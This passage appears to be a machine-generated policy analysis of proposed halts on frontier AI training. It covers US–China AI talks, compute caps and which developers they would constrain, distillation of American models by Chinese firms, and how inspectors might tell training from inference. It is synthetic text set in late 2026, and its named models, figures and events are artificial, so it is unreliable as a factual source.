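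| European Union | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes, within the EU |
| China | Public AI services, whatever their size | Not in the AI rules, but informally yes | Yes, within China |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus other criteria | No explicit power | Possibly, if the release breaks the law |
| United Kingdom | None | No | No |

### What Trump and Xi want

Trump has clearly rejected slowing down AI. In September, as prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter rules, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. After his summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping later that month, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation"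 of AI. He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch.

Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown is China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," and he argues that a leader shouldn't "open it up" to a rival. Published estimates put the lead for recent models at well under a year. If Trump's figure were right, it would weaken his case against a modest slowdown, because a company with a year's lead can lose six weeks and still be well ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the AI talks with China, told CNBC that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks.

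China's position sounds more cautious but is vaguer. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not propose slowing development. Responding to the American-led declaration on supply chains the same week, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

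China's government is more willing than the US government to let an international body set rules for AI. In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which could write governance rules and might be based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that he also wanted AI to be a "public good for the international community", which is an argument for spreading the technology. China is behind and short of chips, so it has an obvious interest in sharing. It might also gain from a halt that stopped those ahead of it from advancing, but Xi has not asked for one.

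### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This made the proposal easier to discuss but excluded the American policy that most limits Chinese training.

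At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel and to continue the dialogue in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", though the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue. Neither government's announcement mentions a limit on training or on anything else.

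Bessent had somewhat larger hopes for November, saying on the 10th that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a later agreement, because two countries can't enforce a capability limit unless they measure capability the same way.

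The Shenzhen meeting produced little on frontier models. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The most concrete result was about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement was missing from every written statement released after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, Xi and Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that one in writing.

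Even the alert channel was not yet working in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. United Daily News reported that the next dialogue was set for 27 November, but we found no report that it took place.

### Could the two countries agree on a limit?

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, so they have had several chances to discuss a limit on training, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Most analysts who follow the talks are debating much smaller steps.

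The more hopeful commentators want to build on what exists. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) for regular contact, so that officials know whom to call when something goes wrong. Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese magazine Caixin in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), thinks the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That seems realistic, because China already requires an assessment before a public launch and California makes frontier developers publish a report when they release a new model, so the two sides could compare existing practice. Such an agreement would still not restrict training.

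The clearest support for a real limit comes from the hardwired pause proposal, which depends on the United States and China being able to check each other's chips.

Others doubt that even the smaller steps will go far. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. He suggested that the two sides start with something easy and build trust. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, called the new chip rule a source of friction and said Washington should take concrete steps to address it. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects military AI to cause deadly mistakes repeatedly "until a catastrophic error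 forces everyone to reconsider". Some supporters of a training halt likewise think it may take a disaster to change governments' minds.

The export controls probably make a bilateral limit harder to reach, because from Beijing's perspective the United States is restricting Chinese training while refusing to restrict its own. An American offer to cap both countries' training runs at the same level would be more even-handed, and China might find it attractive. No Chinese run is known to have come near 10^26 FLOP, so a cap at that level would barely affect Chinese developers today but would stop the largest American runs. Trump therefore has little incentive to offer one.

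The two governments would also carry out an agreement differently. Xi could pass the limit on to Chinese companies informally and almost immediately, but American officials would struggle to confirm that he had. Trump could ask the companies that signed his accord to comply, and journalists, employees and outside evaluators would have a fair chance of noticing if one didn't. But he would probably need Congress to pass a law to make the limit binding.

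## Which companies each kind of halt would cover

Compute thresholds are easier to picture as chips and days. Scher and colleagues take an H100's speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip, so 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

In the same 29 days, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP and 100,000 would reach 10^26. A start-up or a university could rent the smallest of the three clusters. Mistral's chips are nearly equal to 10,000 H100s, and each of the five leading American developers had the equivalent of at least 600,000 at the end of 2025. A company with fewer chips could reach the same totals by running them for longer, and a cap on training compute would still apply to it, because the cap limits the total and not the speed.

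### Covered and constrained developers

Only some of the developers a halt covers would have to cancel or shrink a training run. For example, a worldwide cap of 10^26 FLOP would cover the Swiss institutes that trained Apertus, but they could use 15 times as much compute for their next model as they did for Apertus and still comply.

To work out which companies each kind of halt would cover, we need to know what they plan to train, which they rarely disclose. Anthropic is the exception, having disclosed a pre-training run that it has moved to January. A lack of money is unlikely to stop that run, because Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). We inferred which kinds of halt would cover the other companies.

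We mark a developer as "constrained" if there is good evidence that it can train beyond the limit and some sign that it is still training large models. "Covered only" means the developer's known training stays within the limit. "Outside" means the rule doesn't apply to it, and "unknown" means we have too little evidence to choose a label.

The table covers 33 developers and assumes that each rule applies worldwide. Eleven are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-ups Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. Ten are Chinese: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. The other twelve are the developers elsewhere that have trained, or may have trained, a model using more than 10^24 FLOP.

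| Halt | American developers | Chinese developers | Developers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at today's best model | Constrained: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google. Unknown: the other eight | Covered only: all ten, for about the first half-year | Covered only: all |
| Cap of 10^26 FLOP | Constrained: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI. Unknown: the other seven | Unknown: ByteDance, Alibaba. Covered only: the other eight | Covered only: all |
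| Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Constrained: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta. Unknown: the other six | Constrained: Moonshot, ByteDance, Alibaba. Unknown: the other seven | Constrained: Mistral. Unknown: Cohere, Aramco. Covered only: the rest |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Constrained: all except Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which are unknown | Constrained: all ten | Constrained: Mistral, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, Mohamed bin Zayed University. Unknown: the rest |
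| Limit on the use of compute | Constrained: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta. Unknown: the other six | Constrained: DeepSeek. Unknown: the other nine | Unknown: Mistral. Outside: the rest |
| Stop on making training-capable chips | Covered only: those that design such chips, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Outside: the rest | Covered only: those that design such chips, including Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba. Outside: the rest | Outside: all |

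### Evidence for the doubtful entries

The ceiling row uses Claude Fable 5.2 as the best model because it led the Intelligence Index in November with 65 points. OpenAI and Google were slightly below the ceiling, at 62 and 60, but their next generations of models would almost certainly exceed it. We don't know how good SpaceXAI's and Meta's next models will be.

A capability ceiling is also awkward to apply in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A company under a ceiling would probably have to test its model during training and stop if it scored too high.

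At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the evidence is strongest for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and grades the figure as high-precision, and Grok 4 took slightly more. But SpaceXAI might not be planning another run that large. OpenAI's entry is based on an outsider's guess about GPT-6 Astra's chips, and Anthropic's is based on a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4.

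Google is on the list because of its hardware. Epoch's largest listed figure for a Google model is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023, but a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would now take less than 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's estimated fleet. Meta has the hardware too, but its largest known run, for Llama 4 Behemoth, was about half the cap (5.2 × 10^25 FLOP), and Epoch made that estimate while Meta was still training the model. We left Meta as unknown because there is so little evidence about what it has trained since.

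No Chinese run is known to have come close to 10^26 FLOP. How close ByteDance and Alibaba have come is unknown, because they train abroad on large rented clusters and publish little about their biggest runs. The other eight companies are probably well below the cap. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight release so far. Training that model up to the cap would take about 160 trillion tokens, more than three times the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

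The 10^25 FLOP cap has the most unknowns of the three compute caps, because so many developers are close to it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro probably passed that level if post-training is included, but its successor, V4.1-Flash, used less than half as much compute in pre-training. Z.ai passed it with GLM-4 and then did smaller training runs. Huawei's Pangu Ultra was only 10 per cent above it. The last known Nvidia and Microsoft runs of that size date from 2024 and 2025, and we found no sign of a successor to either.

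Almost any serious general-purpose model would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek pre-trained even its light model, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens with 13 billion active parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*), which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. We therefore mark all ten Chinese companies as constrained, although Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax publish too little for us to calculate theirs. The same reasoning applies to Amazon and Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion to train frontier models.

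The Korean entries are firmer. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives about 8.2 trillion pre-training tokens and 33 billion active parameters:

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (8.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a better figure than the 2.8 × 10^24 we got from the planned chips and days. If SK Telecom used all the planned time, its chips achieved about 23 per cent utilisation, not the 40 per cent we assumed. The same error would lower our estimate for Mistral Large 4 to 1.7 × 10^25, which is still above 10^25. SK Telecom's previous model had as many active parameters as its new one (*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026)) and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so it took around 2.0 × 10^24. Both SK Telecom models would therefore exceed a 10^24 cap.

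Upstage has stayed just under 10^24 FLOP. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 15 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens using 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP. We still mark Upstage as constrained, because the roughly 1,000 B200 chips the Korean government now provides to each team would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days.

Mohamed bin Zayed University passed the cap with K2-V2 in 2025. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models that is probably the successor, judging by the name. The largest has 23.6 billion active parameters and would reach 10^24 FLOP after training on about 7 trillion tokens. The smallest was pre-trained on 5 trillion, so the largest was very likely trained on at least 7 trillion.

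### Lower caps reach more countries

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would constrain four developers, all of them American. A cap of 10^25 would constrain nine, including five American ones, and a cap of 10^24 would constrain 24, including nine American ones. If we also count every developer whose status is unknown as constrained, Americans make up 11 of 13, 11 of 24 and 11 of 33 at the three caps. A high cap therefore falls mainly on American companies. Lower caps add Chinese companies and Mistral first, then Korean developers and a university in Abu Dhabi.

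This happens because the American lead is much larger in training compute than in capability, so a compute cap can be set far below what the leading American companies use and still not cover a company like Moonshot.

A capability ceiling would constrain Chinese companies much sooner. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put them about six to seven months behind. If they kept up that pace, a ceiling set at the level of today's best models would constrain them from the summer of 2027. A fixed cap of 10^26 might not constrain Moonshot or DeepSeek by then.

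More developers will probably exceed a fixed cap as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. Even if the lower figure is right, a cap at that level would probably constrain some of the companies we mark as unknown.

The last two rows of the table don't follow the pattern, because they don't limit the size of a run. Under the shares Lifland and colleagues suggest, a company could use about 5 per cent of its compute for work other than outside inference and published safety research. If OpenAI put that share of its December 2025 compute into a single run, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about five and a half months. SpaceXAI would need about 15 months, so in practice it could not match its own largest run.

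DeepSeek might find the rule hardest to comply with. Most of its compute goes to training, roughly the opposite of what the rule would require, and it could not easily find enough inference work to meet its quota. The rule was designed for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would restrict DeepSeek, which a 10^26 cap would not. Any developer that gives its weights away could have the same problem.

A halt on making training-capable chips would cover only the developers that design such chips. It would not formally cover developers that only buy or rent them, but their growth depends on chips that nobody has made yet. The halt would not stop any training run that fits on existing hardware.

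### Three legal settings

The next table does the same for an American law alone, an agreement between the United States and China, and a global agreement. The first number in each cell is how many developers we mark as constrained. The second also includes those we mark as unknown.

| Halt | US statute alone | US–China agreement | Global agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at today's best model | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 at first | 3 to 11 at first |
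| Cap of 10^26 FLOP | 4 to 11 | 4 to 13 | 4 to 13 |
| Cap of 10^25 FLOP | 5 to 11 | 8 to 21 | 9 to 24 |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP | 9 to 11 | 19 to 21 | 24 to 33 |
| Limit on the use of compute | 5 to 11 | 6 to 21 | 6 to 22 |
| Stop on making training-capable chips | None at first | None at first | None at first |

With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a US statute would bind every developer in the world that we mark as constrained. Adding China would assure the United States about the future, but as far as anyone outside the companies knows, it would not stop any Chinese run today. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a US statute would bind only nine of the 24 developers, so supporters of a lower cap would need China's participation more.

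The companies could not easily replace a statute with an agreement of their own. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown raises antitrust problems under the Sherman Act, because it can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, so the companies would probably want a new exemption from Congress. No federal AI law gives an agency the power to make companies pace their development. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could already require this with little setup time, which may be true of the auditing.

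A US–China agreement would not cover any of the twelve developers in the rest of the world. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, we mark nine developers as constrained, and the agreement would cover eight of them, all but Mistral. At 10^24 FLOP, it would miss five of the developers we mark as constrained.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes something between the second and third settings. The United States and China would negotiate with every other country that has advanced chip manufacturing, and export controls would then keep high-end hardware from countries that stayed out. On our reading, the negotiations would include South Korea, because of Samsung's factories, but not France. A cap of 10^24 FLOP under such an agreement would constrain LG, SK Telecom and Upstage from the start. It would not apply to Mistral, which trains much larger models, until France joined, though Mistral would have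 trouble buying new chips in the meantime.

The same proposal lets an international agency lower the limit to make up for better algorithms. If the agency started at 10^26 and moved down through the caps in the table, the limit would constrain mostly American companies at first and nearly every company later.

### Revenue tests and parent companies

Whether a halt covers a company can depend on details of the law other than the cap. For example, a halt that applied only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws would exempt Safe Superintelligence, which by 2025 had raised enough money for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but had no product.

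A revenue test would also treat similar Chinese companies differently. DeepSeek would be at or above the line, depending on which estimate of its revenue is right. Z.ai would not have been covered at any point in 2026 if the test used revenue from the previous calendar year, although its annualised revenue had passed the line by August.

California's test also counts the revenue of affiliates. A law with the same test would cover LG AI Research because of LG's revenue, and Google DeepMind because of Google's. Upstage has no large parent and might not be covered, although it competes in the same government programme as LG.

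Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large developers as companies rather than cover individual models. They write that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the compute used to run it, so rules based on training compute can quickly go out of date. Their proposal concerns regulation in general, but a halt that followed it would still cover DeepSeek after a small run like V4.1-Flash, and Z.ai after GLM-4.7. However, a rule for large companies could miss a small one that is about to do its first large run.

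### Place of training

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, each country would have to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training above the cap. Whether jurisdiction follows the company or the data centre makes little difference for most American developers, because their known sites are in the United States. It makes a large difference for ByteDance and Alibaba, which have training runs in Malaysia. China would have to stop those runs if jurisdiction follows the company. Otherwise, a US–China agreement would not cover them, and nobody would have a duty to stop them unless Malaysia joined.

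Legislators drafting an American statute would face a similar choice. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, so a law that covered every data centre in the country would apply to some of their training. It would not cover Mistral, which trains in its own European data centres.

### Counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Whether a cap of 10^24 FLOP would cover Upstage may depend on which training compute counts towards the total. Its Solar Open 2 was 10 per cent below the cap after pre-training. Upstage then trained twelve specialist models and combined their skills in one. If all that work took more than about a ninth of the pre-training compute, the total passed the cap. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is in the same position at 10^25 FLOP, with an even smaller margin.

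The treaty by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training. It also sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. Without this lower cap, anyone could download a model trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP and keep improving it.

That lower cap would keep OpenAI and Anthropic from doing much more reinforcement learning on their current models, a limit the main table doesn't show. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about three days. The cap would also cover companies that never pre-train anything. Someone fine-tuning Kimi K3 would reach it after about 160 billion tokens, though ordinary business fine-tuning would usually stay well below that.

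SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 0.3 trillion tokens after pre-training (*A.X K2 Technical Report*), which took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. Under the treaty, SK Telecom could probably repeat this post-training on an existing model, but it would need approval because the run is above 10^22 FLOP.

Developers could not stay under the caps by training with lower-precision numbers, because the treaty counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

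### Cloud owners and chip makers

Some halts would cover far more chip owners than developers. The treaty by Scher and colleagues applies to any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server exceeds that limit, as do three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The treaty would therefore cover Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and, on our reading, many universities and companies that only run other people's models.

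These owners would have 120 days to move their chips into declared facilities. After that they would need approval for every transfer, with 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

A cap on training compute alone would require less of cloud owners. A law might require them to refuse a run above the limit, but they could rent the same chips to someone else. They would also lose little under a limit on the use of compute, because inference for customers needs chips too. A halt to making new chips would hurt their growth most, although the chips they already own would probably become more valuable.

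The White House accord would be a poor basis for a halt that relied on cloud owners, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have not signed it. Its six signatories met officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed dates for carrying it out, including an end-of-year deadline for external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Besides the developers in the table, a halt to chip production would affect AMD, Broadcom and TSMC. TSMC would lose a large part of its business. It is based in Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty led by Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to it, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement with the United States.

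## What developers outside a halt could still do

An American statute would leave the ten Chinese companies free to train larger models, and a US–China agreement would leave Mistral and the Korean developers free to do so. Developers outside the halt could catch up with the halted companies, but to overtake them they would have to make advances with nobody ahead of them to copy.

The published lags of three to seven months give the age of the American model that the best Chinese model has just matched. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower needs to reach today's best model. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on the follower's compute and talent. If the frontier stopped advancing, a developer seven months behind would reach it in seven months at its present pace,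 but in fourteen at half that pace. How long followers would take to catch up therefore depends heavily on how much of their pace comes from copying.

### Distillation

A developer that distils a stronger model pays for each answer once and can train on it many times. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

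American companies say Chinese developers do this secretly. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

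That month three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, published an advisory that named those five companies and a sixth, StepFun. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but did not claim that it had ordered it.

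China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Moonshot gave a more specific denial, saying that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. The public can't check either side's claims because only the American companies have the logs, and they compete with the companies they accuse.

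*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a distillation experiment with a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school mathematics problems. The model solved less than 1 per cent of them at first, 3 per cent after training on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on the written reasoning of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning helped much less on a harder set of problems, where the model scored 11 per cent with answers alone and 12 to 16 per cent with reasoning. The model may be too small to learn much more.

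How well a distilled model performs depends on its size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its output. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 73 per cent, close to R1's 80 per cent, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29 per cent. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and it calls the evidence patchy.

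Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doesn't think distillation is crucial, partly because reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns Anthropic described in February. That is enough to improve post-training, though it is only about 1 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. But Anthropic's September count was about twelve times as high as the one he was discussing.

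Events in the autumn provided a rough natural experiment in how developers fare when they can collect less data from other companies' models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed the safeguards for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

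Losing access to the outputs of American models would therefore slow at least some followers, but they could make up for part of the loss with more compute. If DeepSeek needed five times as much compute to train a model as good as V4-Pro, the pre-training run would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 14,000 H100s running for 100 days, which is well within reach of a large Chinese company. The experiments leading up to it would probably need more compute too.

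During a halt on training, followers could keep distilling existing models by collecting their answers, as long as the halted companies kept selling access. Lambert also points out that a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he thinks had helped to train it.

### Published research and stolen weights

Developers behind the frontier can also learn from papers, from people who change jobs, and from seeing that something works. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

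Epoch doubts that followers can overcome a tenfold gap in compute by copying the leaders' methods. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime. The leaders can also copy, especially from developers that publish their models. Under a one-sided halt, the leaders would stop advancing during the follower's run. They could still read Chinese papers, but they could not use the ideas in larger models.

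Open weights save followers even more work. A developer outside the halt could download Kimi K3 and continue training it, without repeating Moonshot's pre-training.

A follower that stole the weights of a closed model would reach the frontier at once, provided it had the chips to run the model. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* claims that nobody has stolen a frontier model's weights. An undisclosed theft is possible. The post also cites a conclusion by RAND, an American research institute, that no frontier laboratory is close to being secure against the most capable state attackers.

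A halt would make stealing a model more valuable, because the stolen model would not go out of date within months. But it would also give companies more time to improve their security, and there would be fewer new models to steal.

### The followers' own chips

To overtake the halted companies, a follower would need to train a model with more computing power than they used. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have about 3.6 million H100e, not counting what they rent abroad. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take about 145,000 H100e for 100 days, or 4 per cent of that total. China could probably do such a run if it concentrated enough suitable chips in one place.

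A research programme takes much more compute than a single training run, though. Epoch reports that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. William Fithian, who co-wrote the hardwired-pause proposal, told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. That may well be right, since OpenAI had the equivalent of about 5.5 million H100s by October if its fleet kept quadrupling every year. But the comparison matters less under a halt, because OpenAI could not use its fleet to stay ahead.

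The supply of new chips is a bigger problem for China, because Huawei probably produces only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. He said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

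The Business Times reports that Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers. A person familiar with its operations estimated that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around mid-2027.

### Would an American halt slow China?

Lifland and colleagues think so, because Chinese developers would have less to distil and steal.

Anthropic argues for using export controls and measures against distillation to secure "a commanding lead" for democracies by 2028. A halt in the United States alone could bring about the close race with China that Anthropic wants to avoid. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China meaningfully lags only on compute, specifically on making enough AI chips. If that is right, a halt would give up the main American advantage while Chinese companies kept building up their compute.

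But Anthropic's account of how China has kept up gives Lifland and colleagues some support. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, Anthropic attributes China's progress to smuggled and rented American computing power and to distillation of American models. If those are the main reasons, Chinese progress would slow once there were no new American models to learn from, and would slow further if the United States cut off China's access to the chips.

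An American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American ones, according to NDTV. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The releases planned for 2027 should provide better evidence. If Chinese developers fall much further behind while the safeguards hold, distillation was probably important. If the lag stays about the same, they were probably relying mostly on their own work. However, the American rule on foreign data centres took effect about five weeks after Anthropic reported its results, so a longer lag could come from either the rule or the safeguards. Comparing developers that rent data centre capacity abroad with those that train mostly in China would help separate the two effects.

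Evidence about whether Chinese developers can catch up wouldn't settle whether they could overtake American ones. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. We would expect this if Chinese developers can't lead, but also if they could lead and have had much less compute. A Chinese model that reached the top of the index through methods nobody else had used would be good evidence that Chinese developers don't need a leader to follow. On present evidence, we think a one-sided American halt would slow Chinese developers but not stop them from catching up within a year or two. We are far less certain whether they would then go much further.

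*America First* argues that if China can't overtake the United States soon, the United States has time for a limited slowdown of its own. People usually assume that slowing down requires worldwide coordination because China would otherwise overtake.

### How a compute cap weakens

Even a worldwide cap would become easier to defeat as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need only 10^24 after:

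log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The table gives the same calculation for other rates. The last column shows how much compute a developer would need today to match what 10^24 FLOP will achieve in three years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^25 to become 10^24 | Today's equivalent of 10^24 FLOP in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10^25 |
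| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 4.1 × 10^27 |

The draft treaty's ban on efficiency research is based on the threefold estimate, and 1.8-fold is the lowest published estimate of algorithmic progress alone (the highest is 5.3-fold). We include the sixfold and sixteenfold rates to show what would happen if better data, distillation or a breakthrough added to that progress. DeepSeek's two models of 2026 provide a rough check, though they are only one pair. DeepSeek reports that the second matched the first less than a year later with 2.3 times less pre-training compute.

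All these rates come from a period when companies could train as much as they liked, and a halt might well reduce them. Researchers need experiments to test whether a method works, and some need large ones to test whether it still works at scale. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Developers under a low cap would gain less from these methods.

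However, a cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and no other restriction, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done about 6,000 runs of the maximum size in 100 days, enough for a very large programme of efficiency research. To keep the cap effective, a government would have to limit total training compute or the research itself, or keep lowering the cap.

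### Telling training from inference

Training and inference look different at a large site. The chips in a training run repeatedly combine their adjustments to one model's parameters, so they exchange a lot of data for weeks at a time. In inference, a small group of chips can answer a request on its own, and the workload rises and falls with demand. Inspectors could look for these patterns in network traffic, electricity use and job logs. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, or rerun a random sample of requests to check that the declared model had produced the answers.

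Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise. Most of its compute goes to generating attempts, according to Lambert, and this is the same work as inference. Unlike in inference, the developer then uses scores of those attempts to change the model, so inspectors would need to see what happens to the outputs.

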